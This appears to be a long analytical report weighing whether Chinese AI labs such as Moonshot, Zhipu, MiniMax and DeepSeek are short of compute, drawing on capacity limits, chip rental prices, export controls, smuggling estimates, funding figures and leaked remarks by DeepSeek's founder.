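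K3's size made the problem worse. A group of chips running the model has to hold all of the model's parameters in memory, even though each token uses only some of them. At half a byte per parameter, which is about as small as labs usually go, K3's parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion, so one copy of K3 would need 18 H100s for the parameters alone, plus memory for users' text. Moonshot therefore couldn't add capacity a few chips at a time.

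The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that Moonshot also split its membership in two, one for the app and website and one for programming, to spread computing power more evenly. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, the parameters others need to run the model, so no other company could serve the excess demand. It planned to release them by 27 July. The episode therefore doesn't disprove the idea that open source reduces the need for compute, as The Decoder joked it did. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that an open release lets other companies run the model on their own machines. Those companies may then keep the revenue, so Moonshot would still want more chips of its own.

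### Moonshot's money and its training chips

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2025, Moonshot's founders were franker about training. They said they used Nvidia H800s, which weren't as good as the best chips in the US, and that they had fewer chips than American labs but put every card to good use. They didn't name anything specific that the shortage had stopped them from doing.

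A month later Yang Zhilin, the chief executive, told employees in a letter that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan in cash. He planned to spend the $500 million from its latest funding round on expanding its GPU stock more aggressively and speeding up K3. Yang evidently expected to be able to buy the compute he wanted. Five months after that, Liang Wenfeng reportedly doubted that DeepSeek could find enough chips to spend its money on. Both could have been right, because DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round was about fifteen times as large and may have exceeded the value of the chips available.

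By March 2026, Moonshot was valued at $18 billion, four times its valuation three months earlier, and was trying to raise another $1 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). It still ran out of capacity four months later. This is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because Moonshot had planned for far fewer users than it got.

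### Zhipu limits its sales

Zhipu had a similar problem in January with a subscription that gives programmers access to its GLM models. According to AI CERTs (2026), a company that sells AI certifications, Zhipu announced on January 21 that it would limit new subscribers to a fifth of the previous daily number from January 23, to protect existing users from slow service at peak times. At the Beijing summit eleven days before the announcement, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had described a GPU shortage at universities but had not mentioned one at Zhipu.

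On 12 February Zhipu raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30%. Li and Cash reported for Reuters that the aim was to accommodate a rapid increase in users. A price rise and a sales limit both reduce demand, but a price rise also brings in money for more compute. If Zhipu could have rented as many machines as it wanted and still made a profit on each subscriber at the old price, it would have had little reason to raise the price or limit sales.

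It isn't clear that Zhipu made a profit on each subscriber. In the first half of 2025, before this rush, its cloud business took in 29.1 million yuan and cost 29.2 million to run. A year earlier, it had kept about 29% of its revenue after such costs. If margins were still near zero in January 2026, extra customers brought Zhipu hardly any profit, and limiting their number would have made sense even with plenty of chips for rent. The higher price would then have been a way to stop losing money as well as to ration compute.

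### What the start-ups told investors about compute costs

Zhipu and MiniMax had to describe their costs and risks to investors before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's research and development spending rose from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 2.2 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it was nearly 1.6 billion, and 虎嗅网 reports that more than 70% of that, at least 1.1 billion yuan, went on computing services.

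In the same six months, Zhipu paid only about 36 million yuan for the computing services it used to serve customers, and spent about thirty times as much on developing models. It could spend so little on serving customers because about 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, where the customers had to supply the chips. Within a year, Zhipu went from needing compute almost entirely for training and research to turning subscribers away.

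Money was a real concern for Zhipu in 2025, unlike for Liang, who said in 2024 that it had never been the problem. Zhipu was spending about 327 million yuan a month, and its 2.55 billion yuan in cash at the end of June 2025 would have lasted less than eight months. Short-term investments and bank credit extended that to more than two years by October. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that about 70% of the proceeds would go to research and development of general-purpose models. In July 2026 Zhipu tried to raise about $4 billion more, roughly six times as much, again partly for research and development, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

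Zhipu told investors that its dependence on outside suppliers for compute was one of its main risks, because interruptions or price changes could hurt the business. Its five largest suppliers, across all types of purchases, accounted for half of what it bought. For a company that rents compute, a chip shortage would lead to such interruptions or price increases.

MiniMax's costs were similar. Its operating expenses rose from $14 million in 2022 to $290 million in 2024, mainly because it bought more cloud computing from other companies to train its models. It warned investors that many competitors had greater technical, financial and data resources and might spend more on training and infrastructure. This was a warning about being outspent, and although "technical resources" could include chips, MiniMax did not say there that it had money it couldn't spend.

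### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US has targeted Zhipu more directly than the other two. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the company and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to buy US technology covered by the export rules. The department said Zhipu's AI research helped modernise China's military. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* describes the company as the first Chinese developer of large language models to be listed.

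Zhipu replied on WeChat that the US decision to put it on a trade blacklist had no factual basis. It said it had all the core technology it needed to develop models, so the listing would "not significantly affect its business", as translated in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Core technology is different from compute, because a lab that owns all its code can still need other companies' chips.

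Zhipu told investors that between 2022 and June 2025 it had not relied on any item covered by the US export rules, and that its directors expected no material harm in the near future as long as Washington did not widen the restrictions. This is a surprisingly strong claim from a company that bought and leased computing hardware in those years. Perhaps Zhipu didn't count the chips in its cloud suppliers' machines, since the US rules on renting them were still loose.

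Zhipu, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, told shareholders in its results for 2025 that its GLM models now ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. The claim covers inference but not training. It also doesn't cover how many chips Zhipu can get, so it doesn't conflict with the sales limit in January.

### Fifty out of a hundred

MiniMax has been the most direct of the three about compute for building models. It titled its early December 2026 announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and wrote that persistent constraints made very large models especially difficult to train. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. The active count is within the "tens of billions" that Liang gave in May for the largest Chinese models, and less than half of the 150 billion he thought DeepSeek might need to match Anthropic's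 best.

At a company event in Shanghai on 6 December, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie said M4 was probably the best model in China but gave it only 50 points out of 100. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that he gave it this score because limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Their article for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, paraphrases Yan instead of quoting him.

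In Chinese reports of the same talk, Yan also attributes M4's low score partly to how MiniMax had divided its compute. In 证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, he says that reinforcement learning had used only 20% of the company's total compute, and that he planned to raise the share to 50% for the next version. In MiniMax's announcement, the 20% is relative to the compute used for pre-training, which makes reinforcement learning's share a sixth of the two combined.

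Yan's plan also gives an idea of how much more compute he would like. Suppose MiniMax has 100 units and spends 20 on reinforcement learning and 80 on everything else. To raise reinforcement learning's share to half without cutting the other work, it would need 160 units, or 60% more. If it can't get any more, it has to cut the other work from 80 units to 50. Yan didn't say which he expected. MiniMax could also train for longer on the same machines, as it had already been doing, since it finished pre-training M4 about two months before the release.

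凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026) lists the lack of compute as one of four difficulties with M4, along with an immature model design, unfinished systems and a need for more high-quality data. Yan did not blame compute for the previous model, M3, which had disappointed the company. He said that only one department had been working on language models at the time, so he reorganised MiniMax to have the whole company work on a single goal. His complaint about M4 is more believable because he could have blamed M3's failure on a chip shortage and did not.

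### What a 55-fold gain can and can't fix

According to Chi and Xu, Yan said M4 had become 55 times as efficient overall in two months. They don't explain what he was measuring. Pre-training had ended about two months earlier, so the gain probably came too late to reduce the compute used for it. It must have helped mainly with running the model, either for customers or during reinforcement learning, when a model produces huge numbers of trial answers.

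MiniMax's announcement explains some of the methods. A standard model compares each new token with all the text before it, and stores data about that text in fast, high-bandwidth memory. M4 uses only a small part of the text, about 0.2% of the data by Yan's account. MiniMax says the new design needs a quarter as much memory per token as the previous version and generates text eight times as fast. The design also moves most of the stored data to ordinary solid-state drives, and fetches what the model will need next while the chip is still working on the previous step. If the eightfold and 55-fold figures have the same baseline, something else must account for the remaining factor of about seven.

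Whether the work became eight or 55 times as efficient makes little difference to the shortage of training compute. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30% to 40% of the compute it uses for research and development. If the share was 35% before the gain, and the whole gain applies to this work, an eightfold gain would free about 31% of research and development compute, and a 55-fold gain about 34%. The remaining work, presumably mostly pre-training and experiments, would be as short of compute as before unless MiniMax gave it the freed chips.

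MiniMax also says that at 100 tokens a second per user, M4 on Huawei's 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, with half the memory capacity and 13% of the computing power. This doesn't show that the Huawei chip is better, because the models differ too. MiniMax credits M4's design for the result, and M4 might do even better on a GB300. The 13% figure would mean that it takes nearly eight 950DTs to match one GB300 in raw computing power, while Liang had counted four. That is much less encouraging for pre-training, which depends more on arithmetic than inference does.

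### Who blames export controls?

Moonshot, in its July notice, and Zhipu, in its reported reasons for limiting sales and raising prices, both pointed to demand and did not mention US policy. Shen ended the story about Kimi with a paragraph on US export controls and China's efforts to catch up in chips. That is reasonable background, but Moonshot did not make that connection in the statement Shen quoted.

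MiniMax came closest to blaming US export controls. It wrote that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had been a primary limit on how fully it could use its compute, "given the relatively limited HBM resources available domestically". It did not mention the US controls on HBM, and HBM has been scarce and expensive everywhere. Still, "domestically" suggests that China is worse off than other countries, and the controls would be an obvious reason.

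The November rule on renting chips abroad is a much less likely cause of M4's problems, because MiniMax finished pre-training M4 more than a month before the rule took effect.

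## Do the labs' conduct and outside estimates show a shortage?

If Chinese labs are as short of chips as their leaders say, we would expect them to ration their services, pay more to rent chips, leave part of their chip budgets unspent, go to a lot of trouble to get compute by other routes, and release models late. Some of these signs are weak. A lab may ration a free service because it brings in no money, rents can rise everywhere at once, and models are late for many reasons. Unspent budgets and expensive workarounds are better evidence, because a lab that lacked only money would have neither.

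The evidence on budgets is mixed. Tencent's accounts confirm that it spent less than planned in 2025, but its capital spending has grown sixfold since then. Liang is the only source for the 30 billion yuan that DeepSeek reportedly expected to have left over.

### DeepSeek limits its free chatbot

Since 15 November 2026 DeepSeek has restricted its free app and website. Caixin quotes two notices that begin "due to insufficient compute". Under one, users could no longer continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity, and under the other, the chatbot would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) adds that some users reached a new daily quota in less than two hours. DeepSeek made no general announcement and didn't say when it would lift the limits.

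The rule about old conversations saves inference compute under either of two proposed explanations. An idle conversation needs no processor time, but 差评 (2026) explains in *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* that resuming one takes a lot. A chatbot has to process the whole conversation again for every reply, and DeepSeek avoids most of this work by saving intermediate results on disk for a few hours to a few days. If a user comes back after that to a conversation of 200,000 characters and types "hello", DeepSeek has to do as much work as for 15 to 40 ordinary exchanges. 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) reports another theory, that idle conversations take up scarce memory on the chips. This is less convincing, because DeepSeek is unlikely to keep last week's conversations in its fastest memory.

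The service had been unreliable for weeks. 南方都市报 counted ten faults on DeepSeek's status record between 2 October and 15 November. Most only slowed the service, but one on 15 October lasted more than four hours and also affected paying developers, whom DeepSeek compensated with credit. Bad software can cause such faults as easily as a lack of machines, so these faults are only weak evidence for the claims in the notices.

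DeepSeek exempted those paying developers from the November limits. An industry insider told Yicai Global that the company might have to choose between training models, serving them and offering free chat. Free chat would be easy to cut. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little effort into them. So the limits show that DeepSeek had too little compute for free use, which is a less serious shortage than having too little for training.

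Some users said they would happily pay, but DeepSeek had no subscription to sell them. A company with spare machines would normally offer one, unless it was still working out how to charge. DeepSeek may have been doing that, since a developer found code for managing quotas and references to a "coding plan" on its website. If DeepSeek starts selling subscriptions without adding machines, the limits will look more like a first step towards a paid service than a sign of shortage.

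The US rule on renting chips abroad can't have been the direct cause, since Washington released it a day after the limits began.

### Rents rose everywhere

Renting AI chips became much more expensive in 2026, but most published prices are for the world market. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported in June that the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 was about to rise from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour. A one-year lease on an H100 had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. Capacity for customers without a contract had sold out, and the expected wait for an order of 1,000 GPUs was 12 to 15 months.

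By September, the four-year-old H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, although older chips normally get cheaper. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the rise to a lack of newer chips, citing prices from the trading platform Ornn. Over those 30 days, the price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3.

These prices are good evidence that compute was scarce, but not that it was scarcer in China than elsewhere, because American labs were paying more too. 中财网 reported that cloud companies in China and abroad had raised their AI compute prices by up to 34% because their own supplies cost more. The effect of US rules would appear as a difference between a chip's price in China and its price elsewhere.

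*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, had surged to $2.8 million. The size of the premium is unclear because racks hold different numbers of chips. Each chip would cost about $39,000, hardly a premium, if the rack held 72, but $350,000 if it held a single server of eight. The surge is therefore more informative than the price itself, although part of it presumably reflects the same worldwide scarcity.

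The world market seems to have moved into surplus towards the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that appeared within a few weeks. The November rule may have contributed, since data-centre owners who can't rent to Chinese companies need other customers. If so, falling rents abroad would be a sign of a worse shortage for Chinese labs, and the gap between prices inside and outside China would be worth watching.

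### What Moonshot would lose abroad

Chinese labs have done much of their most demanding work on machines in other countries. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin describes conversations with practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, who put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One called them "less than H100". Graylin concludes that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they reach through partners abroad. The practitioners are anonymous, but they had little reason to criticize Chinese hardware at a Chinese trade show.

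This route was already narrowing before Washington acted. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia was imposing a quota on its overseas cloud partners that required at least 51% of the business to be non-Chinese.

Moonshot seems to have depended on overseas machines more than most labs. According to The Information, Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises November reports by Reuters and The Information, in which insiders expected that losing all overseas compute would lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major models from six months to twelve or more. Kimi K4 would then not appear until about the middle of 2027. That is consistent with K3's release in July 2026, since a six-month gap would have put K4 in January 2027 and a twelve-month gap would put it in July.

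The forecast gives some idea of how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad. Suppose that the time between models has a fixed part, such as planning and testing, and a part that depends on compute:

time between models = fixed time + (compute required ÷ compute available)

If all six months depend on compute, a delay to twelve months means Moonshot would lose half its compute. If three of the six months don't depend on compute, the other three would have to stretch to nine, which means Moonshot would lose two-thirds of its compute.

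| Fixed part of the six months | Compute-limited part, before and after | Share of compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months, then 12 | 50% |
| 2 months | 4 months, then 10 | 60% |
| 3 months | 3 months, then 9 | 67% |
| 4 months | 2 months, then 8 | 75% |

So if the insiders are right, at least half of the compute Moonshot uses to develop models is probably overseas. This assumes Moonshot would not respond by making K4 smaller or finding other chips. If it found other chips, its overseas share would have to be even larger to cause the same delay.

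The delay is still only a forecast by unnamed people, and some overseas data centres may get licences to go on serving Chinese companies.

Zhipu has already missed a release date. KIberblick reports that the company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and was now aiming for the end of the year, but that the new US restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions probably didn't cause the first delay, because a model due in November would have been nearly finished when they took effect on the 19th. By 17 November, Caixin had also noted that Chinese labs were releasing models more slowly and turning to tools and application suites to keep growing.

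Another possible cause is American labs' measures against distillation, which KIberblick also blames. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had shut Moonshot out and that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If those models work less well for distillation, K4 could be late even if Moonshot had all the chips it wants.

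### Restricted chips inside China

Some chips reach China despite the rules. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network, though 32 chips would fill only four ordinary servers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in the models. Such traces can identify the chip but not the country it was in, so a Chinese lab could equally have trained the model abroad.

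The largest estimate, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer, faster chips. A million H100s would be about 50 times the stock that Liang reportedly gave for DeepSeek in May.

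If the estimate is even half right, "China can't get advanced chips" isn't literally true, but that doesn't mean the labs have enough. Buyers of smuggled chips pay more, get no support from Nvidia and may wait months for a delivery that never comes. They would not accept these terms if they could order the same chips normally. The estimate also covers the whole country, and a million chips spread among many owners may leave a particular lab with very few that it can use together for a large training run.

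### How large is the gap?

Most outside estimates of the compute gap between the US and China are smaller than Lin Junyang's figure of 10- to 100-fold or the twentyfold gap that Liang reportedly described.

The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed outside estimate in October 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the US has acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, which are useful because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

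| Source | Date | What the figure covers | US compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | January 2026 | An impression of the two countries | 10 to 100 |
| Liang, in the transcript | May 2026 | An impression of the compute behind past results | About 20 |
| Wu Hequan | September 2026 | "Global computing capacity" | About 2 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 7 |
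| Avi Parrack | October 2026 | AI compute | About 9 |
| Dan Wang | November 2026 | Compute capacity | About 7 |

Parrack's figure is from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and Wang's is from Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. They may well rest partly on Epoch AI's data, so they shouldn't count as two further confirmations.

The outlying estimate comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the US share at 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures seem to cover all computing, including the ordinary servers that run websites and banking systems, of which China has a great many. A lab can't train a large model on those servers, so the figures are weak evidence about AI compute.

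Epoch AI's method probably understates China's share somewhat. Customs records can miss a chip quietly sent from Taiwan to China through Malaysia. They also omit the chips Huawei makes in China, but this matters less. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce only about a 25th as much compute as Nvidia. Chinese labs can also rent chips in Malaysia that no one counts as China's. So until November, the compute Chinese labs could use was probably more than a seventh of the American total.

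Lin's range therefore overstates the gap between the two countries as a whole, except perhaps at its lowest end. If the US had 72% of the world's AI compute and a hundred times as much as China, China would have 0.7%. None of the estimates is nearly that low.

Individual labs may be much further apart. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough to power about 1.4 million H100s, which is nearly 70 times the 20,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had five months later. This comparison is very rough because Friar was describing her own company, most of those machines may have been serving ChatGPT, and OpenAI's newer chips do more work per watt than an H100. But the estimated gap between these two labs is well inside Lin's range, and it suggests that Liang's one-twentieth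 is, if anything, a little high for DeepSeek.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China for AI. They think it can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. Because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, the campus would have only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

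A sevenfold gap between countries, a 14-fold gap between their big data centres and a 70-fold gap between two labs can all exist at once if China spreads its chips more thinly. Liang reportedly complained about this, saying that too many Chinese companies were building foundation models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also have far more chips than DeepSeek, so comparing OpenAI with any of them would show a smaller gap.

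These estimates don't explain the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the labs' limited compute, especially at start-ups, to export controls and limited capital.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Three figures for DeepSeek's chip stock are in circulation, and they differ partly because they count different chips. High-Flyer publicly acknowledged 10,000 A100s, which it had bought by 2021. In November 2024 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H200 and H20. The third figure, from the May 2026 transcript, is about 20,000 "H-series" equivalents.

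People often repeat Patel's number as 50,000 H100s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, did so on television in January 2025. But that month SemiAnalysis broke its estimate down into about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the much weaker H20s. It also said that DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, an H20 about a sixth as fast and an A100 about a third as fast, which makes the figures easier to compare:

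| Figure | Date | Where it comes from | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 2021 | High-Flyer's public statements | About 3,000 |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | 2024–25 | SemiAnalysis's estimate | About 25,000 |
| 20,000 "H-series" equivalents | May 2026 | The transcript | 20,000, if he meant H100s |

The last two still conflict, although they now look close. Liang reportedly said that most of the 20,000 had arrived within the previous month or two. In that case DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100 equivalents in early 2026, while SemiAnalysis estimated that it and High-Flyer had 25,000 a year earlier. Liang may have left out old chips, or those that High-Flyer used for trading. SemiAnalysis may have counted H20s that DeepSeek ordered but never received, or its estimate may have been too high. If the transcript is accurate, Liang's figure deserves more weight, because he would know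 the number and SemiAnalysis had to guess it from outside.

The choice doesn't matter much to whether there was a shortage in 2024, because even 25,000 H100 equivalents were few by American standards. Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s that September.

The transcript also mentions Chinese chips. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. By Liang's ratio, these equal about 4,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or perhaps 9,000 H100s, which would be a big addition to a stock of 20,000. It isn't clear whether he had already counted them. He told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

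In this context, he reportedly said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's products more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He didn't say which rules he meant. The obvious reading is that they were Nvidia chips without the required US licence, although Beijing has restricted some imports too. Tencent and Alibaba have more to lose from such purchases than DeepSeek because they have foreign shareholders and large businesses abroad.

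If the translation is right, the remark weakens any claim that the controls leave DeepSeek with nothing to buy. It also makes every count of DeepSeek's chips less reliable, because a company is unlikely to disclose hardware it wasn't supposed to have. But the word used was "some", and in the same conversation Liang doubted that he could spend even half of his new money on chips that year. This suggests that the grey market couldn't supply all the chips DeepSeek wanted at an acceptable price.

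### Kimi K3 as a counterexample

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best argument against a serious shortage. Cain (2026) reports in *China has subverted the AI race* that when the model launched in July 2026, independent evaluators placed it third on a leading index of AI capability, behind two American systems. Moonshot is a start-up with much less money than Alibaba or Tencent, yet it can't have been very short of compute if its model ranked third.

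K3 shows that a lack of chips does not keep Chinese labs away from the frontier altogether. Graylin's judgement that scarcity had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis" fits a lab that can produce such a model.

But K3 is poor evidence about how many chips there are in China, since Moonshot apparently depended on Nvidia chips in other countries to develop it. Renting abroad was a way around the shortage, so K3's success doesn't show that there was no shortage. K3's ranking also doesn't show that Moonshot had enough machines to serve its users, and the company paused new subscriptions within two days.

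K3 also came later than the American models it was catching up with, and a follower needs less compute. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. By the same arithmetic as for Liang's one-twentieth, a lab with a seventh of its competitor's compute can stay nine months behind if the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about 13-fold a year. To stay six months behind, it would need a 49-fold fall. A 13-fold fall would be fast but imaginable, while a 49-fold fall would be hard to explain without a great deal of distillation or more chips than anyone has counted.

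K4 will be a better test than K3, because Moonshot may have to finish it without the overseas machines. If the licences don't come and Moonshot still releases a model as competitive as K3 in January or February 2027, the insiders who predicted a delay until the summer will have overestimated how much Moonshot needed those machines.

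## Are money, data or talent scarcer than compute?

A lab can be short of several things at once. Chips are its main constraint only if extra chips would help it more than extra money, better data, access to stronger models or more experienced people would. There is a serious case for each of these alternatives, and Liang himself supplied some of the evidence.

### Revenue and funding

OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than the Chinese start-ups and have raised far more from investors. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张 gives Epoch AI's estimates of their annualised revenue, which is recent monthly revenue scaled up to a year.

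| Company | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Fundraising in 2026 (partial) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $30 billion in February |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $122 billion in March |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion in its January listing; a $4 billion share offering in July |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | About $7.5 billion by August |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | $7.4 billion by June; another $7.5 billion nearly complete in September |

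The figures for the American rounds come from GMT8 Press' *Global AI Investment*, and Moonshot's total comes from Huxiu. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that DeepSeek's revenue had more than doubled in a few months, partly because it raised its prices. Older revenue figures are therefore still in circulation, such as the $500 million in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

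Together the three Chinese start-ups earn less than 4% of what the two American companies earn, and they keep a smaller share of it. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is about 65%. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that estimate along with Zhipu's margin of 26%. If those margins still held in September, Anthropic's revenue was about 36 times Zhipu's, but it had about 90 times as much left for research on new models and everything else, at about $42 billion a year compared with $470 million.

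Investors have made up part of the difference. According to Rhodium, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. But Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter alone. The Chinese start-ups also have fewer kinds of investors to turn to. Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that the new money came mainly from state-backed yuan funds, and that dollar investors had only recently begun to consider investing in China again.

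### Could the start-ups pay for American amounts of compute?

If Nvidia could sell freely to China, DeepSeek could buy 500,000 H100s at $30,000 each with the roughly $15 billion from both its funding rounds, leaving nothing for salaries or electricity. That would be 25 times the stock Liang reportedly cited in May, but only about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to very roughly 1.4 million H100s, or $42 billion worth at the same price.

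DeepSeek could try to raise the full $42 billion. At the $74 billion valuation that China Money Network reports, the new investors would get about 36% of the company, which a determined founder might accept. Finding those investors would be harder. According to Rhodium, investors had put 282 billion yuan of equity, also about $42 billion, into the entire Chinese AI industry by 21 August.

Huxiu reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu are both building gigawatt-scale data centres. By the same arithmetic, filling one would take about 700,000 H100s, or $21 billion. DeepSeek's two funding rounds would not cover that, and Zhipu has raised less.

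The start-ups look better off compared with an American lab a year earlier. Epoch AI cites projections from December 2025 in which Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic therefore expected to spend about $9.7 billion in 2025, and DeepSeek's two funding rounds would pay for a year and a half of spending at that rate. So chips limit DeepSeek more than money does until its compute has grown many times over, and only then would money stop it from matching today's American labs.

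More chips might also bring in more money. Moonshot and Zhipu both turned customers away in 2026, and Zhipu's annualised revenue still grew about twentyfold between January and August. But Chinese labs usually let anyone run their models, so they don't get all the revenue from them. On 26 August Zhipu offered GLM 5.3 Flash at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies can sell access to the same model. 张 reports that 12 competitors were serving it a day after the first competitor appeared, and 26 by mid-September, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. In 20 days Zhipu's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model rose by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Extra inference chips would therefore bring in revenue less reliably for these labs than for OpenAI.

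The big Chinese companies have more money, but they too spend much less than their American counterparts. The rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to make capital investments of about $140 billion in 2026, against more than $785 billion for six American companies, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The American figure is about 5.6 times the Chinese one, which is close to Epoch AI's sevenfold gap in compute. But some of the low Chinese spending is itself a result of the chip shortage, so these figures don't show that money explains nearly all of the compute gap. Tencent, for example, spent less than it planned in 2025 because it couldn't get the chips.

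Still, the Chinese companies no longer have plentiful cash. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months of 2026, five big American companies took on a net $163 billion of debt. Rhodium says the Chinese AI industry relies more on selling shares and on bank loans.

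### Half the core researchers were labelling data

Liang's remarks to investors in May 2026 are good evidence that data was scarcer than chips, at least for part of DeepSeek's work. In The Low Down's translation of the leaked record, he says that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, which means writing or checking the examples that teach a model what a good answer looks like. At this stage, he said, solving AI "comes down to labelling data". He said high-end labelling was no cheaper in China than in the US, and DeepSeek couldn't invest in it as American labs did, whether it hired contractors or did the work itself. It was therefore labelling the cheaper data first.

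Later an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after the funding round. Liang said it would, but that high-quality labelling wasn't usually limited by capital. He said DeepSeek already had enough money to expand the work as fast as possible, and that the limit on its pace "isn't set by money or cards". The bottleneck, he said, was time, because Chinese labs had been working seriously on the problem for only half a year.

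These answers conflict about money. Perhaps Liang meant that DeepSeek couldn't match what American labs had spent on data over several years, but could pay for as much data as it could organise in the next year. Someone has to find the experts, write their instructions and check their work, and a bigger budget speeds this up only so far. On either reading, chips were not the immediate limit.

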